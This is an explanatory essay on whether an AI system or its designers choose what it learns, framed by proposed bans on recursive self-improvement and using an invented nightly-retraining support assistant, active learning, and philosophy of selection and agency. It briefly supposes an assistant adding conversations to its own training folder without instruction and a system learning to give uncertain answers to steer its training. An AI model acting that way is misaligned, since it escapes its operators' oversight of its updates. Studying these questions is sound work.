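# Who chooses what an AI system learns: the system or its designers

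## The question, and the parts of a learning system it concerns

In March 2024, computer scientists and governance experts met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on the risks of advanced AI, and agreed on a list of "red lines" for the technology. One of them, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is that no AI system should "improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award in computer science.

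The demand is still current. In September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, civil society groups urged governments in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until developers can do it safely. RSI is AI improving itself in such a way that each improvement helps produce the next.

It is hard to say when an AI system has improved "itself", because people write the procedures by which it learns. They decide what counts as a good answer, write the code that adjusts the system, and often write the rule that picks the next batch of training examples. Suppose such a system gets better overnight, with nobody working on it. We could say that the system improved itself, or that its designers improved it with a scheduled program. A self-modification ban is a legal or treaty rule that forbids AI systems to change or improve themselves, either entirely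 or without human approval. Such a ban covers the overnight improvement under the first description, but arguably not under the second.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is, and argues that how people draw the boundary around a system affects how well they understand what it can do. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development. Answering either question requires some basic vocabulary.

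### What training does

A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights by working through examples, called the training data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of an email filter. People label emails as "spam" or "not spam", the system learns patterns from the labelled emails, and the filter then sorts new mail by those patterns.

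Training also needs an objective, which is a measure of success. For each email, the spam filter's training procedure compares the model's verdict with the human label, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The European Commission distinguishes explicit objectives, which a developer encodes directly (such as a function to minimise), from implicit ones, which an observer can only deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. Implicit objectives may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. A designer can therefore write the objective in the code without knowing what objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour.

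Some examples move the weights much more than others. The usual penalty for a classifier is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct label. If the filter gave the correct label a probability of 0.99, the penalty is about 0.01 and the weights barely move. At 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69, and the correction at the model's output is fifty times as large as at 0.99. So the selection of examples considerably affects what a model learns, even when the objective and the code stay the same.

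An update, as the word is used here, is a lasting change to the system: to its weights, to its stored memory or to the code around the model. "Lasting" excludes a good deal. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, reviewed 114 studies of self-improving systems and separated four kinds of change:

- a correction to the answer for the current task only;
- a persistent change to weights, prompts, memory, tools or code that affects later tasks;
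- a change to the "improver", the procedure that proposes changes;
- a change to the evaluator or to the definition of success.

A chatbot that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake has made the first kind of correction on the list. It has not updated anything, so it may make the same mistake again later.

### A support assistant that retrains every night

In an invented example, a retailer runs a customer-support assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a day. Each night, a program ranks the day's conversations by how sure the model was of its answers, measured by the probability it gave to its own best answer. The program then updates the model's weights by retraining it on the 100 conversations where it was least sure, using the record of how each case was finally settled as the correct answer.

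The designers are the people who built the assistant and wrote its training procedure, including the ranking program. They have never seen any night's 100 conversations. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and may approve or refuse its updates. Here the operator is the retailer, which switched on the nightly job and has left it running.

The retailer is made up, but its method is an ordinary one called active learning. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes the most common arrangement, in which a procedure starts with a small set of labelled examples, scores a large pool of unlabelled ones, and selects those that look most informative. In the experiments in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), each selection strategy picks 100 documents per round, and one picks those on which the classifier is least confident.

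Training a model on the documents it is most uncertain about can improve its accuracy. Settles reports a test in which a model learned to tell baseball documents from hockey documents. It reached 81% accuracy with 30 labelled documents chosen for the model's uncertainty about them, compared with 73% for 30 chosen at random. Both runs used the same type of model and the same number of labels, so the eight-point difference came from which documents were chosen.

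The retailer's method differs from the textbook one in that nobody needs to read the selected items. In most active learning, a human annotator labels them, so at least one person reads them.

Whether this assistant improves itself depends on the definition. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses a broad one, which covers any system that takes part in making itself, or merely its outputs, better by some evaluator's standard. The assistant meets this definition if the retraining works, because its own confidence scores determine which conversations are used for it. A stricter reader would say that people built an improvement process and the assistant is only what they apply it to. In the list of changes above, the assistant's weights change every night, but the ranking program and the standard for a correct answer stay the same.

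The technical literature does not settle who or what chooses the data, because sources attribute the choice differently. Settles describes a learner "allowed to choose the data from which it learns". Olsson (2009) goes further and puts the learner "in control" of that data. The definition on IEEE's *Active learning* page says the learning algorithm selects the examples. *TypiCore* (2026), a paper on active learning for time series, attributes the choice to the "active learning strategy", meaning the selection rule. All four describe the same family of procedures, so the wording makes no difference to an engineer, but it matters a good deal to someone who has to apply a ban.

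### The rule and what it picks

Much of the confusion comes from using "choice" for two things. A selection rule is the procedure that decides which data, task or modification the system uses next. An instance choice is the particular item that the rule picks on one occasion. For example, if the rule is "take the 100 conversations with the lowest confidence", one instance choice might be Tuesday's conversation with a customer about descaling a kettle, because it was among those 100.

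A little notation makes the relation exact. On night *t*, the rule *R* takes two inputs, the current weights *θ*ₜ and the day's pool of conversations *U*ₜ, and returns the hundred:

*S*ₜ = *R*(*θ*ₜ, *U*ₜ)

The training procedure *T* then turns the old weights into new ones:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*θ*ₜ, *S*ₜ)

The designers wrote *R* and *T*, but *U*ₜ comes from customers. The designers also supplied the weights for the first night. From the second night on, the weights depend on what the rule picked before, so the hundred picked on Monday help determine the hundred picked on Tuesday. After a year, the designers could still know the rule exactly but not know what it picked last night unless they checked.

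There are also about 6.5 × 10²⁴¹ possible outcomes, one for each way to choose 100 conversations from 10,000. Given the weights and the pool, the rule selects one of these outcomes each night, with certainty if the ranking involves no randomness. The rule fixes the outcome, but the people who wrote the rule do not know what the outcome will be. Much of the dispute over attribution is about which of these two facts should weigh more. Attribution is the judgement that a given choice was made by the system, by its designers, by both or by no one.

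### Three kinds of case

The retailer's assistant is an example of designed-in selection, in which the system runs a selection rule that humans wrote and intended it to run. An emergent choice is a choice of data, goal or update that the model initiates and that no one wrote into a rule. An example would be if the assistant had access to the retailer's files and began adding conversations to its own training folder without instruction. A mixed case is a human-built loop in which a trained model writes or judges its own training material. An example would be if the designers had the assistant invent 100 difficult customers each night and practise on them.

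The boundaries are not always sharp. Even in the designed-in case, the model's weights affect the ranking, so the model influences every selection. But it contributes only numbers, which a human-written program sorts. In the mixed case it contributes much more, because it generates the examples or evaluates them.

### Cause, choice and responsibility

People who argue about whether a system "chose" its training data are often arguing about different questions: what caused the selection, who (if anyone) made it, and who is responsible for the consequences. The kettle conversation shows how different the answers can be. Suppose the record of how the case was settled contained a mistake, the assistant learned the mistake overnight, and the next day it gave another customer advice that led to a burn.

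The selection had many causes, including the ranking rule, the weights left over from the night before, and the retailer's decision to leave the job running. The customer's odd phrasing was also a cause, since a plainer question might have produced a more confident answer. So were the other 9,999 conversations, because the ranking is relative: on a day with harder questions, the kettle conversation would not have been in the bottom hundred. Yet nobody would say that the customer chose the assistant's training data by phrasing a question badly. Causing a selection is not enough to count as choosing it, so a complete causal history of the night would still leave open who made the choice.

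The choice of this conversation could be attributed to the designers, the system, both, or no one. The designers specified what a conversation had to be like for the rule to pick it, but they had no particular conversation in mind. The system produced the scores that put this conversation in the hundred, but had no influence over what the scores were for. Perhaps both made the choice, at different levels. Or perhaps no one did, if choosing requires some awareness of the alternatives, because the designers never saw the alternatives and a sorting program probably isn't aware of anything.

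In law, the question of who is responsible for the burn need not wait for one of those four answers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for injuries that a defective product causes. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault. A court judging whether a product is defective must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. According to the recitals, which explain the reasoning behind the articles and are more direct in the text published by the Council of the European Union, the maker of a product designed so that it can start to behave in unexpected ways should still be liable for any resulting harm.

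A manufacturer might reply that the assistant was sound when it was released and learned the mistake later. The European Union allows this kind of defence, but not where the defect is due to software, or to a substantial modification of the product, within the manufacturer's control. The legal definition of control includes being able to supply updates. So if a court accepted that the bad advice was a defect in the software, it could decide who pays without asking who chose the kettle conversation.

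This is a sensible way to compensate people, but a manufacturer's duty to pay for what its product learned does not show that the manufacturer chose what it learned. The rule in the recitals is aimed at behaviour that the manufacturer did not expect. Liability also does not settle moral blame, which usually depends on what people knew or should have known.

The question of choice is harder to avoid under a ban on self-modification than under liability law. Liability law applies after an injury and determines who pays for it. The Beijing demand prohibits an activity before any injury has happened, so its enforcers have to be able to tell when a system is improving itself and when people are improving it. They also have to decide what counts as approval. The retailer, for example, approved the nightly job once, when it switched the job on, and has not looked at any update since.

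## What it means to select something

Whether the support assistant selects its own training data depends on what "select" means. In the weakest sense, selecting is only sorting, as when a sieve lets small balls through. In a stronger sense, it is choosing whatever fits a description, as when a diner orders the fish of the day without asking which fish it is. In the strongest sense, it is choosing for a reason of one's own. Drafters of weapons law face the same ambiguity when they write about systems that "select" targets.

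To test these senses, it helps to give the kettle conversation a number. Call it conversation 4,812 of the day's 10,000.

### Sorting

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober used a toy to explain natural selection. *From Toys to Games* describes it as four platforms with balls of different sizes and colours inside. The platforms have holes, which are widest at the top and narrowest at the base. Shaking the toy sends the smallest balls to the bottom. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, the toy collects the green balls at the bottom, but because of their size rather than their colour.

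Sober's terms for the difference are "selection of" and "selection for". *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) defines them for living things. There is selection of a trait when organisms with the trait are fitter, on average, than organisms without it. There is selection for a trait only when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. In the toy, there is selection of green balls but selection for small ones. *Philosophy of Biology* (Sober, 2000) gives the example of zebras that run fast but are vulnerable to a disease. If the same zebras have both traits, both spread, although there is selection only for speed.

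Experiments can separate the effects of two traits that always occur together. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, so every animal with one trait has the other. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, suggests muffling the noise without changing the pumping, then stopping the pumping without changing the noise, and seeing how each change affects the animal's survival and reproduction.

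The same test works on the retailer's ranking program. Suppose the model has low confidence on questions about kettles, and customers mostly ask about kettles in the morning. The hundred conversations selected each night will then include many from the morning. But if the model isn't given the time of day, changing a conversation's time stamp won't affect its rank, while changing the model's confidence will. So there is selection of morning conversations, but the selection is for low confidence.

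The test can also identify causes that the rule doesn't mention and that its authors may never have thought of. For example, the customer's odd phrasing helped put conversation 4,812 in the hundred, so there was selection for odd phrasing too.

Some philosophers doubt that a mindless process can select for anything. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* that natural selection cannot favour one of two perfectly correlated traits over the other, because it has no mind and because no laws determine which traits it favours. Fodor later denied that the book makes this claim. Sober replies that "selection for" describes a cause, and a cause needs no mind behind it. Scientists run experiments to discover causal facts, but those facts hold whether or not anyone runs the experiments. Fodor had already accepted that a sorting toy sorts for shape and not colour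 because of how its mechanism works.

Sober's reply seems right, and it means the ranking program literally selects for low confidence. But a kitchen sieve selects in the same sense. If "select" meant only this, a ban on AI systems that select their own training data would cover a system that only removes duplicates.

### Choosing under a description

Suppose a diner orders the fish of the day, which is hake. Philosophers distinguish two ways of reading her choice. She chose the fish of the day *de dicto* ("about what is said"), meaning that she chose whatever fitted those words. To choose hake *de re* ("about the thing"), she would have had to choose that fish in particular. If anyone did that, it was the cook who bought it.

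One way to tell the readings apart is to replace one description with another that fits the same things. Sober calls "selection for" opaque because this swap can make a true statement about it false, and "selection of" transparent because the swap can't. The same balls in the toy are both small and green, but the toy selects only for smallness. Statements about what people intend are usually opaque too. The designers intended the assistant to train on the conversations it was least sure about, but they didn't intend it to train on conversation 4,812, which was one of those conversations but which they had never heard of.

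The difference is where the intention appears in the sentence. Let *D*[…] mean "the designers intended that …", and let *S*ₜ be the hundred conversations of night *t*, as before.

De dicto: *D*[for every *x* in *S*ₜ, the assistant trains on *x*]

De re: for some particular *x*, *D*[the assistant trains on *x*]

Of the two statements, only the de dicto one is true each night. The de re statement does not follow even if we add that conversation 4,812 was in Tuesday's hundred, because the designers did not know that.

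So the designers chose conversation 4,812 only under a description, and only the running system singled it out. The system did not choose it de re either, because the ranking program handled it as a number with a score attached, whereas the diner could have thought about hake and decided on it. Both sides of the dispute can therefore point to something true. Those who say that a rule's author makes every choice are thinking of the description, while those who say that the system chooses are thinking of the item.

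How much a description leaves open also matters. "Train on conversation 4,812" names the exact item, while "train on whatever would help most" leaves almost everything open. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, call this underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how. They count it among four characteristics that increase a system's agency, along with acting on the world directly, pursuing a goal and planning over a long period. They also insist that calling a system agentic does not shift moral responsibility from people to the system. The retailer's rule scores low on underspecification because, although it leaves the items open, it specifies exactly how to find them.

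### Choosing for a reason of one's own

A diner who orders hake because she likes it has a reason of her own. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske explained what it takes to have such a reason, and his account is general enough to apply to machines.

The account depends on a distinction between triggering causes, which set a process off, and structuring causes, which explain why things are arranged so that the trigger has that effect. In Dretske's example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine a friend's garage door that opens when the day gets warm. Heat triggers the opening by bending a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes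 a circuit and starts the motor. The structuring cause explains why somebody connected the thermostat to the garage door instead of the furnace. They may have wanted to cool the house, let the dog out, or play a joke.

For Dretske, reasons explain behaviour as structuring causes, that is, they explain why a system is set up to respond as it does. In an ordinary thermostat, the bend of the metal strip indicates the temperature, meaning that the two reliably vary together. An engineer connected the strip to the heater because of this. The engineer's beliefs and desires therefore explain the connection, and the reason for the thermostat's response is the engineer's.

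Dretske contrasts this with learning. In his example, a rat lives in a cage where pressing a lever produces food only when a light is on. At first, the brain state that registers the light has no effect on the rat's paw. After enough rewarded presses, that state starts to cause pressing. It took on this role because it indicates the light, and no engineer connected it to the paw. Dretske concludes that the state now represents the light and works as a simple belief, so the rat presses the lever for a reason of its own.

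Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sums up the account in three conditions. A system's output is an action if:

- the system has internal states of some type that are correlated with a feature of its environment;
- the system learns to produce that output when it is in such a state;
- it learns this partly because of the correlation.

An ordinary thermostat meets only the first condition.

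The support assistant's answers to customers may well meet all three conditions, because training shaped them, but its selections do not. Low confidence puts a conversation in the nightly hundred because the designers wrote the program that way, presumably believing that uncertain cases make useful lessons. Training changes the confidence scores but not the link between a low score and selection. On Dretske's account, then, the assistant may answer for its own reasons but selects for its designers' reasons, so showing that a system learns is not enough to show that it chooses what to learn.

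The result would be different if the link itself were learned. Suppose the retailer replaced the ranking program with one that tried several ways of picking conversations and kept the one that led to the fewest complaints. Which conversations the new program picked would then depend on its own record of what had worked.

### Did the designers also choose what the system learned?

One objection is that people arrange learning too. An experimenter decided that the rat would get food only when the light was on, so if the thermostat's response reflects the engineer's reasons, the rat's response would seem to reflect the experimenter's. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, suggests that designers could load a machine in advance with states "destined" to acquire specific, predictable content. Learning would then seem to be a slow way for designers to wire the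 machine.

Dretske can reply that the two links depend on different things. An engineer who wrongly believed that the strip responded to temperature would still have connected it to the heater, so the engineer's belief is enough to explain the connection. The rat's behavior depends on more than the experimenter's belief, because the rat would not learn to press the lever if the food dispenser were broken, however sure the experimenter was that it worked. The experimenter's reasons explain why there was something to learn, but the rat's own history with the light and the food explains why it responds as it does now.

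This reply works well for the rat, but it is weaker when designers control the lesson closely. If a designer supplies every example and correct answer and can predict the result, the learner's own history explains little. The reply is stronger for what the support assistant has learned about kettles, because nobody could have predicted a year of customers' questions.

Another objection is that a system's history should not matter this much. Butlin reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked Dretske why the link has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. If engineers built an exact copy of the trained rat, the copy would press the lever in the same way but, on Dretske's account, for no reason of its own. In *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot*, Dennett (1994) uses "origin chauvinism" for the view that origin alone can make a mysterious difference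 between two otherwise identical things. Dennett was writing about consciousness, but the complaint also applies here.

Butlin offers a partial defence of the learning condition. Without it, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin concedes that a full defence needs more than this.

The objection matters less for attribution than for consciousness. Dennett accepts that origin can settle questions of rights and ownership, and that only a canvas painted by Cézanne counts as a genuine Cézanne. "Who chose this conversation?" is a similar question. If a clerk and a program produced identical lists of 100 conversations, it would still make sense to ask who made which. In practice, though, an inspector could not answer that question by examining the finished system, and would need records of how the system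 came to work as it does.

### Stricter tests

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures from correctly labeled examples. It meets all three conditions, yet it is not natural to call it an agent. Butlin therefore also requires the learning to be sensitive to what outputs lead to later.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, meets this extra condition. Butlin's example is a system that learned Atari games using only the screen and the score. After each move *a* in situation *s*, the system adjusts its estimate of the move's long-run value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), in the direction of this error:

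*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best move in the new situation, and *γ* is the discount applied to future value. A move with no immediate reward can therefore gain value by leading to a position where good moves are available.

Nothing like this happens in the retailer's nightly job. The assistant's uncertain answers affect what it trains on next, but training only compares each answer with how the case was settled. An answer gets no credit for bringing in a useful training example, so the assistant cannot learn to give uncertain answers in order to get such examples. A system rewarded for its accuracy a month later could, in principle, learn to do this.

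*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) proposes a test for agency that does not depend on history. A machine can be an agent only if its behaviour is too complex to explain mechanistically and can be explained by reasons the machine itself gives. The nightly selection fails both conditions, since a simple sort explains it and the ranking program gives no reasons. If we asked the assistant why it picked conversation 4,812, it might give a plausible answer, but that answer would have played no part in the ranking.

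### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Engineers may find the definition of autonomy in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* easier to use. As Chan and colleagues quote it, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on "the prior knowledge of its designer" rather than on its own learning and percepts, which are what it takes in from its surroundings. Russell and Norvig add that a rational agent should learn what it can to make up for partial or incorrect prior knowledge.

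Russell and Norvig, like Dretske, give learning the central role, and Butlin mentions their definition of autonomy as possible support for Dretske's learning condition. But autonomy as they define it comes in degrees and concerns where a system's knowledge comes from, not whose purposes it serves. Their rational agent tries to do well on a performance measure, and it can be highly autonomous even if somebody else chose that measure.

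The selection of conversation 4,812 drew on both sources of knowledge. The designers contributed the idea that uncertain cases are worth training on, and the system contributed confidence scores that reflect its own training. Each night's retraining adds to the system's share, so by this definition the selection becomes more autonomous over time, even though the rule never changes. The choice does not pass from the designers to the system on any particular night.

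Chan and colleagues cite a more everyday definition of "autonomy" as the ability to operate for a long period without a human operator. The retailer's nightly job was autonomous in that sense as soon as it could run unattended.

### Some harder cases

A random sampler would draw 100 of the day's conversations, each with a 1% chance. Nothing about a conversation would change its odds, so the sampler would not select for any feature. The designers still choose under a description, "any hundred". Many computer samplers start from a number, called a seed, that fixes the whole draw. A designer who enters 42 as the seed fixes the hundred as firmly as one who lists them by hand. But if the draw includes conversation 4,812, it would be strange to say that the designer who entered the seed chose it, so fixing an outcome is not enough for choosing it de re.

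A self-tuning thermostat is a better candidate for having reasons. If its owner wants the house at 20°C by seven in the morning and the house warms up ten minutes late on a frosty day, the device starts earlier the next time its outdoor sensor gives a similar reading. After a few weeks, a low reading makes it start early because low readings have coincided with slow heating. This meets Dretske's three conditions for having a reason of its own to start early, although the target of 20°C is still the owner's. Many people will find this too generous. On Butlin's stricter view the device would probably not qualify, because each morning's adjustment only corrects that morning's error and ignores later effects.

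The closest human parallel to the support assistant is a pupil whose teacher tells them to read, each week, whichever book on a shelf has the first page they understand least. One week, that book is *Middlemarch*. As with the assistant, somebody else wrote the rule, the result depends on what the pupil currently knows, and reading the book affects the next pick. Unlike the assistant, the pupil understands the rule, knows which book the rule has picked, and could refuse to read it. The pupil also has a reason to follow the rule, perhaps to read better or to please the teacher, but the reason for preferring difficult books is the teacher's unless the pupil comes to share it. It is more natural to say that the pupil chose to follow the rule than that the pupil chose *Middlemarch*. So the assistant's lack of a human mind is not the only reason its selections are hard to attribute.

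The table applies the three senses to each case, with Russell and Norvig's measure in the last column.

| Case | Does it sort for a feature? | Who chose the description? | Does it have its own reason, on Dretske's account? | Does it rely on its own learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sieve | Yes, size | Its maker | No | No |
| Random sampler | No | Its designers | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, temperature | Its builder, and the owner who sets the target | No | No |
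| Self-tuning thermostat | Yes, temperature | Its builder and owner | Yes for the starting time, no for the target | Yes, for the starting time |
| Pupil with a reading rule | Yes, difficulty | The teacher | Yes for following the rule, not necessarily for preferring hard books | Yes, in judging difficulty |
| Support assistant | Yes, low confidence | Its designers | No, for its selections | Partly, through its confidence scores |

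## The argument that whoever writes the rule makes every choice

On Dretske's account, the support assistant selects conversations for its designers' reasons. Many people would go further and say that the designers make the selections, because a computer only does what its programmers told it to do. Applied to conversation 4,812, the argument has three premises:

1. The designers chose the ranking rule.
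2. The rule and its inputs fixed Tuesday's hundred, which included conversation 4,812.
3. Whoever chooses a rule that fixes an outcome chooses the outcome.

It follows that the designers chose conversation 4,812. If this argument works, it works for any program that people wrote, however much it has learned since. A ban on self-improving AI systems would then apply to almost nothing, because nearly every improvement would count as the work of the people who wrote the code.

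### From Lovelace to Samuel

The argument is older than electronic computers. In 1843, the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

In Lovelace's account, the engine's procedure came from people, but they did not necessarily know or choose the results. She wrote in her notes that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided somebody knew the series of operations. People might even invent mathematical laws, set the engine to work on them and get results they would not otherwise have thought of.

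The physicist Douglas Hartree revived Lovelace's remark a century later. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) reports that Hartree wrote to the *Times* in 1946 to object to the term "electronic brain", arguing that the new machines could do only "precisely what they are instructed to do". In a 1949 book, he quoted Lovelace in support.

Hartree also applied the argument to programs that change themselves. The latest machines stored instructions in the same form as numbers, so a program could alter its own instructions during a calculation. Hartree told the Sydney *Conference on Automatic Computing Machines* (1951) that this was the main point of principle Babbage had not foreseen, but that the machine still needed instructions for making the alterations. He had made the same point on BBC radio that May. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating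 Machines*, quotes him as saying that the machine carries out "literally and blindly" what the programmer has thought out for it. People today make Hartree's argument when they say that a self-retraining assistant is only running its designers' program.

Alan Turing (1950) answered "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He noted that Hartree had left open whether a future machine might learn and "think for itself". Turing also reported that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He suggested that people who think machines cannot surprise us assume that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

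Turing's discussion of learning machines is more relevant to the support assistant. He expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignatorant" of what was going on inside it, even if the teacher could partly predict its behaviour. He also asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which hold for a time, and he compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. In the assistant's case, the ranking rule and the training procedure are like the constitution, and the weights are like the laws that legislatures, rather than the framers, write under it.

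Turing thought a designer could sometimes still determine the result of a machine's learning. In a Manchester lecture from about 1951, quoted by Gonçalves (2024) in *Passed the Turing Test*, he said that suitably chosen experiences could speed up a machine's education. But a teacher could also arrange the experiences so that they automatically built the machine into a form decided beforehand. Turing called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as having a man inside the machine. Gonçalves connects the remark to Lovelace, whose objection would still apply to a machine prepared in this way. So Turing thought it mattered whether the teacher had planned the result. The retailer's designers had planned a method of practice but had no particular final weights in mind.

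The argument reappeared in a *Science* paper by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener warned that learning machines could cause disasters by pursuing the goals people had given them. If the rules for winning a war game did not match what a country really wanted, a machine might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. He recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. It would be odd to say that the apprentice chose the flood, even though he gave the order.

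Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, published a rebuttal in the same journal that September. Samuel had written a program that learned to play draughts better than he could, so he knew that a program could outdo its author. He compared this to a car going faster than its designer can run. He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from them by rules the programmer had supplied. Samuel allowed that a program might one day change its own rules, change the way it changed them, or build a more capable machine, but only after somebody had told it how to proceed. He thought that anyone who believed a machine could develop a will of its own had to believe either in magic or that the human will was an illusion.

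Samuel's rebuttal covers most of what people now mean by recursive self-improvement, and he attributes all of it to the original programmer.

### What fixes the hundred

The first two premises are true in the retailer's case if the ranking involves no randomness. But the rule can't determine a result without its inputs, and one of those inputs is the assistant's weights, which no designer chose.

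Suppose two shops buy identical copies of the assistant, one to answer questions about kitchenware and the other about camping equipment. A year later, an engineer gives both copies the same 10,000 conversations to rank. The copies will probably pick different sets of 100, because one has practised on kitchenware questions and the other on camping questions. The designers did the same thing for both shops, so their choices don't explain the difference.

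Someone who agrees with Samuel could reply that the weights also have a history. The designers supplied the weights for the first night, *θ*₁, and the training procedure *T* that changed them. The second night's selection was therefore

*S*₂ = *R*(*θ*₂, *U*₂) = *R*(*T*(*θ*₁, *S*₁), *U*₂)

where *S*₁ was itself *R*(*θ*₁, *U*₁). If we keep substituting in this way, all the later weights disappear from the formula. After a year, the selection depends only on *θ*₁, *R*, *T* and about 3.65 million conversations with customers, including the records of how the selected cases were settled. The designers supplied everything on that list except the conversations.

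This reply is correct, and it shows that the learned state is not a source of selections beyond what people put in. It does not show that the designers made those selections, since they did not choose what customers would ask. But it does mean that the objection about inputs works only if there are customers.

A system with no customers might learn a board game by playing against itself, with its designers setting the starting weights and the seed for every random number. The designers would then have supplied every input, and their settings would fix every move of every practice game for weeks ahead. But, as with the random sampler's seed, they would not have chosen the moves just by fixing them, and they might be too weak at the game to have found them. The main problem with the rule-author argument is therefore its premise that choosing a rule means choosing whatever it fixes, rather than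 anything about who supplies the inputs.

### Tax laws and the people who pay

Suppose a legislature puts a surcharge on incomes above £200,000. That year a novelist writes a bestseller after two decades of poor sales and has to pay the surcharge. The law and her income together determine exactly what she owes. The legislature chose to tax high incomes more and is responsible for that choice, but it did not choose to tax this particular novelist, whom most of its members had never heard of.

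The case would be different if the legislature had taxed "the owner of any private lighthouse in the county", knowing there was only one and wanting its owner to pay. A general description can be used to single out a particular person. American courts recognise this when they apply the constitutional ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish people without a trial. A law can break the ban without naming anyone if it punishes easily identifiable members of a group.

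The examples of the novelist and the lighthouse owner suggest a better premise: whoever chooses a rule *in order to get* an outcome, knowing the rule will determine it, chooses that outcome. This premise covers the lighthouse tax and Turing's cheating teacher, who arranges the lessons to produce a machine of a planned form. It does not cover conversation 4,812, because the designers did not know their rule would pick it.

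Under the better premise, the designers still chose practice on uncertain cases, since that was the point of the rule. They may also have foreseen consequences they did not want. For example, if customers who write in a second language tend to get uncertain answers, the designers could have predicted that the hundred conversations picked each night would include many of theirs. Although foreseeing this is not quite the same as choosing it, a designer who knew it would happen and went ahead could not reasonably disown it by saying that the system picked the conversations.

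### Parents, evolution and designed people

Another objection is that the rule-author argument would also imply that people don't make their own choices. If whoever sets up a process chooses what comes out of it, a diner's parents might count as having chosen the hake she orders, because they helped shape her tastes. Turing asked who could be certain that their original work was not just "the growth of the seed planted" in them by teaching. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, makes a related point about values: people develop their norms out of ones they already have.

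Samuel could answer that parents control much less than programmers do. Parents do not pick their child's genes one by one, and much of what shapes the child happens outside the home. Evolution is an even worse parallel because, as Sober's account implies, natural selection can cause things without choosing them. Explaining the diner's taste for fish by evolution therefore doesn't show that evolution chose the hake.

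Philosophers who write about free will have invented cases in which somebody has a programmer's control over a person. In these cases, they usually assume determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists believe that people could act freely and be responsible for their actions if determinism were true. Incompatibilists deny this.

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele imagines a goddess called Diana, who lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. From her complete knowledge of the universe and its laws, she works out which zygote (fertilised egg) will grow into a man who brings the event about. She then assembles that zygote, atom by atom, inside a woman. The child, Ernie, grows up to be thoughtful and self-controlled. Thirty years later, he considers his options, decides which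 is best, and does what Diana intended.

The zygote argument has two premises. The first is that Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does, because of how Diana made him. The second is that he does not differ, in any way that matters to freedom or responsibility, from someone with ordinary parents in a deterministic universe. If both are true, nobody in such a universe is free or responsible. Mele presented the argument without endorsing it, because he takes no side on whether compatibilism is true.

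Derk Pereboom, who is an incompatibilist, reaches a similar conclusion with four cases in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). In each of them, a man called Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons, after thinking it over. What changes is where Plum's way of thinking comes from:

- neuroscientists produce it directly, by manipulating his brain as he reasons;
- neuroscientists programmed it into him at the start of his life;
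- his home and community trained him in it strictly when he was a child;
- it developed in the ordinary way, in a deterministic universe.

Pereboom expects readers to excuse Plum when neuroscientists are controlling his brain. He then argues that no change from one case to the next is big enough to make Plum responsible, so Plum is not responsible even in the ordinary case.

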